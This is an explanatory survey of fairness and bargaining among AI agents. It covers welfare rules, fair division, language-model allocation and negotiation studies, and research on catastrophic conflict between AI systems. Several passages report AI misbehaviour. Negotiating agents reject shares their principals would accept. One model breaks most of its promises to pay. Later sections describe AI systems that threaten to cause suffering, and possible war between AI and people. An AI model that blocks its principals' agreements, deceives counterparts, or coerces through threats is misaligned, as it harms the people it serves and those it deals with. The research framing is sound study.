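The Nash rule is also difficult to train for, because learning agents usually receive a reward after each episode. Going to Bach gives a product of 4 × 1, and going to Stravinsky gives 2 × 2, so an agent rewarded with the product after each episode gets 4 either way and has no reason to toss a coin. The coin toss scores higher under the Nash rule, which multiplies the agents' *average* payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5). Researchers therefore need training methods that keep track of those averages over many episodes.

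All these rules also require somebody to express each agent's preferences as numbers. Two strangers who share a cake can agree to take half each without knowing how much either of them likes cake. A rule defined only in terms of payoffs can't express that solution, because the payoffs contain no information about the cake.

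## When is a division of goods or tasks among agents fair?

One of the two strangers can cut the cake and let the other choose a piece. If the cutter makes two pieces that it likes equally, it will be content with whichever is left, and the other stranger gets its favourite. The survey *Fair Division* (2020) notes that Abraham and Lot use this method to divide the land of Canaan in the Book of Genesis. Mathematicians took up the subject after the Second World War, studying who receives which things as well as the payoffs.

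### Four tests

A division is envy-free if no agent prefers another's share to its own. It is proportional if each of *n* agents gets at least 1/*n* of the whole by its own valuation. Both tests use only one agent's valuations at a time, so they don't require comparing utility between agents.

Researchers usually assume that an agent values a share at the sum of its values for the items in it. Under this assumption, an envy-free division of all the items is always proportional. An agent that likes its own share at least as much as every other share must like it at least as much as the average share, which is worth 1/*n* of the whole when there are *n* agents. A proportional division is always envy-free with two agents, but not always with three. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one of three agents values four items at 10,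 6, 6 and 8, and gets the first. Its share is proportional because 10 is a third of the total of 30, but it envies the agent that gets the two items worth 6, since together they are worth 12 to it.

Leximin makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. A rule that compares only the smallest payoffs treats (2, 2) and (2, 5) as tied, while leximin ranks (2, 5) higher. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average gap between agents' payoffs over all ordered pairs, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the average payoff. It is 0 if all payoffs are equal and close to 1 if one agent among many gets everything.

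Leximin requires interpersonal comparisons for the same reason as the smallest-payoff rule. The Gini coefficient requires them because it subtracts one agent's payoff from another's. It also doesn't measure how much the agents get in total, so payoffs of (1, 1) score better than (6, 5).

### Dividing three items

Suppose agent A values three items at 6, 3 and 1, and agent B values them at 5, 4 and 1. If A gets the first item and B gets the rest, their payoffs are (6, 5). A values B's share at 4, and B values A's share at 5, the same as its own, so neither envies the other. This division is also the leximin choice and gives the largest product of payoffs.

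Moving the third item to A changes the payoffs to (7, 4). The total is still 11, so comparing sums doesn't favor either division. But B now values its own share at 4 and A's at 6, so it envies A.

Now divide all of B's numbers by 10, which doesn't affect its preferences.

| Standard | B's values as given | B's values divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | A gets the first item, B the rest | Same |
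| Largest product | A gets the first item, B the rest | Same |
| Largest sum | Tie, with the third item going to either | A gets everything |
| Leximin | A gets the first item, B the rest | B gets the first two, A the third |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | A gets the first item, B the rest | B gets the first two, A the third |

The envy test gives the same result because B's values for both shares shrink by the same factor. Under leximin, B now looks much worse off than A, so B gets the first two items and the payoffs are (1, 0.9). A envies B because A values its own share at 1 and B's at 9.

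Envy-freeness only helps when the agents have shares they could exchange. In the concert game, if both agents go to Bach, agent 2 can't gain by swapping places with agent 1, because it would hear the same concert. The same is true if both go to Stravinsky, so envy-freeness doesn't distinguish the two outcomes.

### Why fairness isn't enough

*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) points out that giving nobody anything prevents all envy. Proportionality rules this out, but it still allows waste. Suppose there is one chocolate cake and one vanilla cake, and A likes only chocolate while B likes only vanilla. Giving each agent half of each cake is proportional and envy-free, but each would get twice as much of what it likes if A got the whole chocolate cake and B got the whole vanilla cake.

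An evaluator who uses either test therefore has to require efficiency as well. Leximin always selects an efficient division, because it ranks a division higher if one agent gains and none loses. A low Gini coefficient doesn't guarantee efficiency, since destroying everything the richer agents have beyond the poorest agent's share lowers it to 0.

### Items that can't be cut

If two agents both want a single item that can't be divided, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. A coin toss gives them equal chances, but the loser will still envy the winner. With many items, checking whether an envy-free division exists can be impractical. If two agents have identical values, an envy-free division has to split the items into two piles of equal value, and nobody knows a fast way to check whether such a split exists that works for every large collection.

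Researchers have therefore looked for weaker tests that some division can always pass. The best known is envy-freeness up to one item, which allows one agent to envy another if removing some single item from the other's share would end the envy.

Two agents can meet this test by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item. The agent that picks first never envies the other, because it chooses first in every round. If we ignore the first agent's opening pick, the second agent chooses first in every round, so removing that item ends any envy.

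However, taking turns can be inefficient. Suppose A values four items at 10, 6, 5 and 5, and B values them at 11, 9, 1 and 1.

| Division | A gets | B gets | Payoffs | Product | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, A first | Items 1 and 3 | Items 2 and 4 | (15, 10) | 150 | B envies A |
| After a swap | Items 2, 3 and 4 | Item 1 | (16, 11) | 176 | None |
| Largest product | Items 3 and 4 | Items 1 and 2 | (10, 20) | 200 | A envies B |

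After the agents take turns, both gain if A trades the first item for B's two items. In work first presented in 2016, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising the product of the agents' values always gives a division that is both efficient and envy-free up to one item. Maximising the sum or the smallest payoff can fail the envy test.

The division with the largest product is efficient because any change that helps one agent and hurts none would make the product larger. To see why this division also limits envy, suppose that A would still envy B no matter which single item we removed from B's share. Rescaling an agent's payoffs doesn't change which division has the largest product, so we can set the value of B's whole share to 1 for both agents. At least one item in that share must then be worth at least as much to A as to B. Let *x* be that item's value to A, and let *a* be the value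 A places on its own share. Since A would still envy B if B lost this item, *a* is less than 1 − *x*.

Moving the item to A changes the product from *a* × 1 to at least (*a* + *x*)(1 − *x*), which equals *a* + *x*(1 − *a* − *x*). Since 1 − *a* − *x* is positive, the product has increased, so the original division can't have had the largest product.

This gives evaluators a reason to use the product that doesn't depend on bargaining skill. In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) consider rules that maximise a continuous function of the agents' payoffs that rises whenever any payoff does. They show that, among these rules, only those that choose the same divisions as the product can guarantee envy-freeness up to one item. The same is true if we allow envy up to any fixed number of items, and if we replace envy-freeness with proportionality.

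For example, suppose there are 100 identical items, each worth 10 to A and 1 to B. Maximising the sum gives A all 100, leximin gives A 10 and B 90, and maximising the product gives each agent 50. With 1,000 items, the gaps under the first two rules would be about ten times as large, so no fixed allowance for envy could cover them.

Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, began maximizing the product of people's values in 2016. When its previous method couldn't find an envy-free or proportional division, it gave each person at least their maximin share, which is the most they could be sure of getting if they sorted the items into piles and chose last. A user tested that method with three people who valued five items equally, and one person got three items while the others got one each. Each person's maximin share was one item, and every division of the five items had the same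 total value, so the method didn't favor a more even split. Maximizing the product would give two people two items each and the third person one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is larger than 3 × 1 × 1.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A division that is envy-free up to one item can still leave severe envy. Amanatidis and colleagues point out that the item we remove could be a house. In the example with four items, the division with the largest product gives A a share it values at 10, while it values B's share at 16, even though an efficient, envy-free division exists. An evaluator who cares most about envy should first look for an efficient, envy-free division and use the product only if there isn't one.

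The guarantee also depends on the agents reporting their values honestly. In the example with three items, A could swap its true values for the second and third items, claiming 1 for the second and 3 for the third. Maximizing the product would then give A the first and third items, raising its true payoff from 6 to 7. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues report that no method can secure honesty, fairness and efficiency together when agents add up the values of their items. Maximizing the product achieves all three when each agent values all the items it wants equally and the rest at zero.

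Maximising the product of payoffs doesn't work for dividing burdens. Suppose two robots are dividing deliveries that drain their batteries, so their payoffs are negative. Payoffs of −5 and −6 have a product of 30, while payoffs of −3 and −4 have a product of only 12, so maximising the product would make both robots worse off. The envy test still works, because we can ask whether either robot would prefer the other's deliveries. But the test is also passed if neither robot delivers anything, even though the customers get no parcels.

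### How language models divide things

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models as allocators. Each model assigned tasks one at a time to 12 smaller models of varying ability. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that require combining facts from several sources. Shi and colleagues grouped the tasks into 63 sequences of 50 so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence. As a result, giving work to the best recipients conflicted with spreading it evenly.

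Efficiency was the number of tasks solved divided by the cost of the recipients' answers, which depended on length. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The overall score was fairness times efficiency, averaged over the sequences. Some simple rules were also scored. One gave each task to whoever had received the fewest, and another chose among the recipients with the best results so far.

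| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Both rules outscored every model, and random choice would have come sixth among them. Most models had a fairness score near 0.5, the score an allocator would get by sharing the tasks equally among six of the twelve recipients and giving the other six none.

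Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but their efficiency results make this doubtful. No model reached 70 on efficiency, while the efficiency-first rule reached 122. GPT-5-High was barely more efficient than the fairness-first rule and far less equal. It may just have been poor at identifying the best recipients. The models were given only the last three turns of the history, whereas the efficiency-first rule used each recipient's results so far. Shi and colleagues also found that models with high ratings as chatbots relied more on the recipients' initial ratings than on their performance.

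The models' choices also changed easily. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their fairness scores by an average of 0.08, while telling them that fairness was valuable in itself raised the scores by an average of 0.02.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide items among people as fairly as possible, and compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same problems. One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money, each worth 1 to everybody.

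| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose person 1 gets item 1, person 2 gets item 2 and person 3 gets item 3. If the money goes to person 2, everyone's payoff is 45, but person 3 envies person 1. If it goes to person 3, the payoffs are (45, 40, 50) and nobody envies anyone. People chose the equal division 55% of the time and the envy-free one 13% of the time. GPT-4o chose the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never chose it.

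Again, these answers don't necessarily show what the models would prefer. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a short list of possible divisions, GPT-4o chose a perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems. Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them, but Gemini and Llama almost never did. So when GPT-4o and Claude had to construct a division themselves, they may have failed to find the equal one. Their explanations often described handing out items one by one to whoever valued each most, and contained errors in comparing the values. Newer models may be better at these calculations.

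### What envy means for an AI agent

The envy test checks whether another share would be better for an agent by some valuation, so it applies to AI agents even if they have no feelings. The valuation should usually be that of the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose two hospitals send agents to divide time on a shared computer. One agent gets ten hours in the afternoon and the other gets six hours at night. If the first agent's reward counts only hours, it has no reason to swap, but its hospital may prefer the six hours because it needs scans processed before the morning. An evaluator should therefore ask the hospital, or swap the shares in a simulation and measure how much of each hospital's work gets done.

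If all the agents have the same principal, no one can envy anyone else's share. A warehouse owner doesn't mind which robot gets the better charger, as long as the work gets done. The recipients in Shi and colleagues' experiment had no principals who wanted the tasks, so an uneven allocation hurt nobody. Shi and colleagues treated the tasks as work opportunities, but the Gini coefficient would be the same if the tasks were unwelcome chores. To say who was treated unfairly, we would need to know whether the recipients' principals wanted more work or less.

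Fairness also depends on whether we count agents or principals. If one company sends nine agents to a negotiation and its rival sends one, proportionality among agents entitles the first company to at least nine-tenths of the whole by its own valuation. Counting the companies instead removes the incentive to send more agents.

An agent may also be harder to satisfy than its principal. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put language models in the place of one of four pirates dividing ten items and compared their answers with those of 150 people. In one comparison, both could see everyone's share, and their own was proportional or met a somewhat weaker standard. People found their share acceptable 86% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, did so 19% of the time. Most of the models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did and other shares less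 often.

The models were better than people at finding mutual gains. When a swap could benefit both sides, the models chose it more than 80% of the time, while people chose it less than half the time. But some people made swaps that helped the other pirate and left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

Han and colleagues warn that a strict agent may block agreements that the people it represents would have accepted. The models in this experiment lost nothing by calling a share unacceptable, so they might be more flexible if refusing meant getting nothing. Before a company deploys a negotiating agent, it can test whether the agent is too strict by offering it shares that the company would accept and counting how many the agent turns down.

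## What happens when agents are built to different standards?

A company can make its own negotiating agent less strict, but it can't choose the rule that another company's agent follows. Developers train their agents separately, each to maximise a reasonable welfare function, but different agreements maximise these functions. The agents fail to agree even though each would cooperate with a partner built to its own standard. Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement.

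### When the choice of rule matters

Suppose both concerts were worth 1 to each friend. The friends could still miss each other, perhaps because of a bad phone line, but the concerts would score equally under every welfare function, and neither developer would have a reason to insist on one. In the symmetric game, the friends' interests conflict, but a shared fair coin satisfies all the usual rules, so their developers still don't need to agree on a theory of fairness. In the lopsided game, different rules lead to different choices, and each developer has a reason to defend the rule that favours its own agent.

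### Four games and two learning methods

Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 with small learning agents in four repeated games.

| Game | Can an agent gain by exploiting its partner? | Do reasonable rules conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Concert game | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. In the asymmetric version, two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the "Disagreement coin". Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the largest total reward. A rule that also gives weight to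 equality lets the agent that gains less from the Cooperation coin take some Disagreement coins.

One learning method was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own reward. A LOLA agent also estimates how the adjustment will change what its partner learns next, and how that will affect its own reward. It can learn to cooperate because doing so teaches its partner to cooperate, even if the developer gives it no welfare function.

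The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does need a welfare function. It punishes partners for departing from the behaviour that maximises that function. To detect a departure, the agent compares its partner's reward with what the partner would have received by cooperating. If the partner has gained too much, the agent temporarily switches to a policy trained to minimise the partner's reward.

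Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents to maximise the sum, and others to maximise the sum minus a penalty for the gap between the two agents' recent rewards. They then compared self-play, where agents meet the partners they trained with, to cross-play, where they meet agents from separate training runs.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the two games where reasonable rules conflict, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The tit-for-tat agents in the concert game kept going to different concerts, but they didn't punish each other for it, because a partner gains nothing by going to the wrong concert.

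LOLA agents also failed in the concert game, although nobody had given them a standard. Some training runs settled on one efficient outcome and some on another, so agents from different runs didn't match. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA agents would also fail in the symmetric version. The symmetry wouldn't help these agents because they have no way to use it.

For the asymmetric Coin Game, they report cross-play scores for the tit-for-tat agents on a scale where 1 is the best possible. Two agents that maximised the sum scored 0.82, and two that also valued equality scored 0.95. Mismatched agents scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent followed which rule. The game's design suggests why. If the agent that gains less from the Cooperation coin values equality, it takes Disagreement coins, and a partner that maximises the sum treats this as cheating and punishes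 it. If the agents swap rules, each follows the rule that favours the other, and neither takes anything its partner would object to. A mismatch is therefore most dangerous when each developer has picked the rule that suits its own agent.

The appendix weakens the evidence somewhat. In the concert game, Stastny and colleagues discarded the agents that were trained to maximise the sum but learned to go to Stravinsky. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes. For the comparison, they labelled the ones slightly closer to the largest sum "utilitarian", and the mismatch caused little extra failure. All the agents also knew each other's reward functions exactly, which rival companies' agents usually wouldn't.

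### A score that admits several standards

An evaluator who scored these experiments by the sum alone would be taking sides in the disagreement. Stastny and colleagues avoid this with their normalised score, which, as described earlier, is the highest score under any of several acceptable welfare functions. The score under each function *w* is:

(*w* of the result − *w* of failure) / (*w* of the best possible result − *w* of failure)

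Here is how the normalised score works in the concert game if the evaluator admits the sum and the smallest payoff, and counts (0, 0) as failure:

| Result | By the sum | By the smallest payoff | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both B (4, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shared fair coin (3, 1.5) | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Both S (2, 2) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Different choices (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score separates agreement from failure without favouring either concert. However, the fair coin scores lower than both concerts, even though many people would call it the obvious compromise. If the evaluator also admits the product, the coin's score rises to 1. Admitting another function can never lower a score, so a generous evaluator will find more cooperation than a strict one in the same behaviour. There has to be some limit on which functions are admitted, because an evaluator who admitted "agent 2's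 payoff" as a welfare function would give a perfect score to an outcome of (1, 11) when (15, 10) was available.

The score also depends on what counts as failure. Stastny and colleagues give a score of 0 to greedily taking every coin in the ordinary Coin Game, but in the asymmetric version they give it to both agents punishing each other so thoroughly that neither collects anything. In the asymmetric version, two agents that ignored each other and took only their own Disagreement coins would score above 0, so a pair that scores 0.12 may be doing worse than agents that never tried to cooperate.

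Within one game, the normalised score works well for detecting breakdowns between agents with different standards, but it is poor for comparing games. It also can't show which agent gave way, because a pair in which agent 2 always follows agent 1 to Bach gets a perfect score.

### An agent that can change its rule

Stastny and colleagues think an agent should not treat a partner with different principles as a cheat. They call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their simple example gives the tit-for-tat agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the action would make sense under another function in the set. If so, it draws from the set again without punishing the partner. Otherwise, it punishes the partner for defecting.

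In the concert game, suppose both agents accept both rules, and each draws one at random with equal chances, drawing again whenever they miss each other. They will miss each other once on average before they match, and are then equally likely to have settled on Bach or Stravinsky, as if they had tossed a shared coin. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

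The scores in the asymmetric Coin Game show the improvement and one exception:

| | Agent 1 maximises the sum, agent 2 values equality | Agent 1 values equality, agent 2 maximises the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their rule | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Agent 1 accepts both rules | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Agent 2 accepts both rules | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Both accept both rules | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making just one agent flexible recovered most of the loss in the first column. In the second column, little had been lost, and making agent 1 flexible lowered the score slightly.

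The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following whatever rule a rigid partner insists on. If we ignore the few concerts they miss at the start, developers who choose between flexible and rigid agents face these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1 insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This moves the bargaining problem from the agents to their developers, who face a version of Chicken. Each developer does best with a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. Stastny and colleagues argue that fear of deadlock gives developers a reason to accept rules besides their favourite, but that reason disappears for a developer who expects the other side to give way.

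A developer might compromise by having its agent draw its favourite rule more often. If both agents draw their own favourite 90% of the time, they match on only 18% of attempts and miss about 4.6 concerts on average instead of one.

Stastny and colleagues also show that no design can avoid the trade-off completely. Suppose each agent follows the rule that favours it, and each rule is an equilibrium when both agents follow it. Neither agent can do better than it would by accepting the other's rule, because accepting is already its best reply. In the concert game, this limits them to (2, 1), which is worse for both than the fair coin. Agents that exceed this limit against partners with other rules can't be playing equilibrium strategies, so somebody can gain by exploiting them. Talking beforehand doesn't remove the limit. Stastny and colleagues state the limit for every mismatch, but their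 argument doesn't cover agents that each follow the rule favouring the other.

### Language models from different developers

Language models usually have no explicit welfare function, but they have bargaining habits from training and can talk to their partners. They also seem to cope better than older learning agents with partners they didn't train with. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between, whereas older reinforcement-learning agents did far worse with unfamiliar partners. However, all players in Hanabi share one score, so they had no conflicting interests to settle.

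In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts as buyers and sellers. When models negotiated with others from the same provider at the same capability level, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. If an OpenAI seller and a Qwen buyer both insisted on their usual shares, the seller's 60% and the buyer's 70% would add up to 130% of the gains. Yet 98.9% of all 9,840 negotiations, including those between copies of the same model, ended in agreement.

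The differences instead affected who got what. When the best models of two providers met, swapping which one was the seller shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. The best Qwen model kept only 27% as a seller against other providers' models. The negotiations were also slow, averaging about three rounds when theory predicts 1.25. That average includes pairs from the same provider, so we can't attribute the delay to clashing habits. Agreement was probably also easier because a contract price can settle anywhere between two offers, while the friends have only two concerts to choose from.

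These habits may not reflect principles of fairness. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agreements between language-model agents depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each side valued the items. Telling a model to follow a principle may not make it do so. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, gave one of two agents an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory, and had the pair negotiate over intensive-care beds, drugs and nursing hours. The agents with a framework didn't consistently follow it.

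Agents can still clash when their instructions differ. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over road space for autonomous and human-driven vehicles. When only one side had a fairness objective, the agreement rate differed by 29 percentage points depending on which side had it. Agreement was also rarer when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense (7% compared with 35%), so agents don't always settle on an even split when the situation suggests one.

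Broken promises cause some failures between models that look like normative disagreement. In the trading game of *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), GPT-4.1 did about as well with Claude Haiku 4.5 as with a copy of itself. But it scored 0 when it moved first with Qwen-3-30B, which kept only 6% of its promises to pay. Having a program enforce the contracts solved the problem. A norm-adaptive agent would not help here, because Qwen wasn't following a different defensible rule.

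A mismatch can also appear after an upgrade. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while those for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that tests its agent against a supplier's would therefore need to repeat the test whenever either side changes models.

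None of these experiments gives two agents rival welfare functions in an asymmetric bargaining problem, as Stastny and colleagues did. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) comes closest to the concert game. In it, older Llama and Qwen models played 50 rounds of a game in which player A prefers opera and player B prefers football. When the models had to answer immediately, the pairs that coordinated nearly always chose opera, possibly because the prompt listed it first. When the models reasoned before choosing, player B started to hold out for football and the pairs coordinated less often. Player B's developer could reasonably want an agent that notices when it always gives way. But if player A's agent is just as firm, the two will fail to coordinate.

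## Why do some safety groups put avoiding catastrophic conflict first?

Two AI systems that command rival armies could lose far more by failing to agree than two language models choosing between opera and football for an evening out. Some researchers therefore care more about whether such systems reach an agreement than about which one they reach. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the British charity that published Clifton's 2020 agenda, has argued for this priority in a series of research agendas.

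Putting conflict avoidance first can change which agents rank best. Suppose one pair of agents always gets 90 of the 100 points available. A second pair gets 99, except that once in 1,000 encounters the agents fight and end up with −5,000. The second pair averages 93.9 points, so it ranks higher by the sum of payoffs. The first pair ranks higher if avoiding conflict comes first, because it never fights.

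The first pair would also have the higher average if a fight lost the second pair more than about 8,900 points, or if the second pair fought more often than once in 570 encounters. An evaluator would have trouble checking either number. In a test of 100 encounters, the second pair has a 90% chance of never fighting, and would then look better by 9 points.

### From threats to suffering

The Center starts from the claim that the worst possible futures contain suffering on a cosmic scale. It calls the risk of such a future an s-risk, and counts suffering as cosmically significant if it is large compared with what we should otherwise expect in the future.

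The second premise is that conflict between powerful AI systems is a main route to such futures. An AI that cares nothing for people might kill them for their resources, but it would have little reason to make them suffer. An AI in conflict with an opponent who wants to prevent suffering could gain leverage by threatening to cause it, and may carry out the threat if the opponent refuses. In the preface to Clifton's agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that such threats, made by AI systems or by people with AI's help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cites the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats have been.

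Clifton expects the stakes to rise with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. More powerful parties can destroy more when bargaining fails. They may also be much better than people at committing to a course of action and predicting one another, which could either prevent conflict or cause it.

The third premise is that researchers can do something about the problem and that few are trying. In a 2021 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else we want from AI. But it acknowledges that the best way to prevent such conflict might be to work on AI safety and cooperation more generally, and that preventing conflict among systems that developers have already failed to align with human goals may be harder than aligning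 them in the first place. The Center still thinks working directly on conflict is worth trying because so few people have explored it.

The field has grown since then. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has more than 40 authors, including Clifton, but still describes the risks from interacting AI systems as understudied.

### Why would rational parties fight?

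War is puzzling if both sides are rational, because it destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two countries want land worth 100 to each, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Both know that country 1 has a 60% chance of winning. Country 1 expects 60 − 20 = 40 from war, and country 2 expects 40 − 20 = 20. Both would do better with any division that gives country 1 between 40 and 80. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching one. Clifton lists three explanations that have become standard.

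One is private information, since each side may know things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't. With the costs above, a settlement is possible only while the countries' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 70 from war, and no split of the land gives both 70. Telling each other what they know doesn't help, because a weak country would also claim to be strong to get more land. The buyer and seller who missed a £20 gain had the same problem, since each had a reason to misstate what the item was worth to them.

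The parties may also fight because they can't commit to a settlement. Suppose country 1 is developing a weapon that will raise its chance of winning to 90% next year. Country 2 would then expect −10 from war, so country 1 could demand all the land. Country 1 may promise to keep to a 60–40 split, which would be better for both than war. But if nothing holds it to that promise, country 2 does better to fight now, when it can expect 20.

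The remaining explanation is that the parties can't divide what they are fighting over. Clifton responds with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries run a simulation of the war that both trust and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. They then expect 60 and 40, and each avoids losing the 20 it would lose in a real war. The simulation works like the shared coin in the concert game, except that military strength sets the odds.

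However, the country that loses in the simulation gets nothing, while it could still expect 20 or 40 from a real war, so the plan works only if something binds both countries to the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes should count as a commitment problem, and Fearon also concluded that essentially two mechanisms can explain war between rational states.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, an evaluator can't learn much about two agents from a single crisis they happened to survive.

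The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as any outcome that is worse for all the agents than some other available outcome. The missed trade and the friends at different concerts would both count as costly conflict. The Center's priority therefore differs from ordinary Pareto efficiency mainly in the size of the losses involved.

### Applying the explanations to AI

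Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that these mechanisms would be especially strong between people and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly equal power. AI capabilities are hard to measure, a war would involve new kinds of weapons, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An AI's power could also grow suddenly if it gained more data and computing power or improved itself. People who expected this would have a reason to attack early, as country 2 did.

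Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may struggle to commit to limits on a war between them. Countries partly solve this problem by sparing each other's cities and treating prisoners well, because each has its own cities and soldiers to protect. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory, so the two sides would lack obvious limits that both could respect.

He therefore suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and designing AI systems that analyse information more as people do. He also suggests giving AI systems territory or a role in democratic institutions. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but it could also make a hostile AI stronger, so giving it territory is riskier than better measurement.

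The model works less well when a party would lose little in a conflict, since that party has little reason to seek a settlement. Goldstein notes that a vastly stronger side would lose almost nothing, as when people step on an anthill. The Center also warns that the AI systems involved might lose little in a conflict that is terrible for people.

For conflict among AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists five causes. Private information and commitment problems are two of them. Agents may also:

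- misread an action as an attack and retaliate,
- make commitments that are incompatible with each other, or
- have no wish to find an agreement, or even want to do harm.

The Center illustrates misreading with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system falsely reported a nuclear launch. In the game of Chicken, two drivers heading toward each other make incompatible commitments if both throw out their steering wheels to force the other to swerve. Clifton worries that AI systems will race to make such commitments first. If each side can watch the other, it may detect a dangerous commitment in time to respond, but it also has more reason to make one, because the other side will see it.

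Of the five causes, only the wish to do harm is clearly a failure to align the AI. The other four could lead to disaster even if each agent faithfully served its owner.

### Measuring what makes conflict likely

Evaluators can't use real wars to test which AI systems avoid conflict. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, which the Center published in 2024, therefore proposes measuring properties that would make an AI more likely to start or escalate a conflict.

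| Kind of property | Examples |
|---|---|
| Missing abilities | Can't find agreements that benefit both sides, or can't design safeguards for bargaining |
| Tendencies | Makes large threats, escalates conflicts, punishes wrongdoers too harshly |
| Preferences | Wants to frustrate others, wants revenge, is indifferent to risk or likes it |

Fighting for the whole territory is a gamble, so an agent that likes gambling may reject a guaranteed share that a cautious agent would accept.

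Taylor wants to rely mostly on behavioural tests for now. Researchers would check whether different tests of the same property agree, whether small changes in wording affect the results, and whether the results predict what a model does in new situations. They would also study where the properties come from. For instance, Maxime Riché was training models to act spitefully in simple games based on the prisoner's dilemma, to see whether they became spiteful elsewhere.

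Taylor acknowledges that the main weakness of this approach is that nobody can simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems well enough to check the tests' predictions. Taylor is also unsure whether findings about current models will apply to more advanced ones, and values the skills researchers would gain more than the tests themselves.

Work on reducing spite in AI systems would probably make the most difference for systems that developers can't fully align. An AI that did exactly what its operator wanted would try to remove its own spite if the operator disliked it, and an operator who wanted a spiteful AI would be reluctant to use methods that reduce spite.

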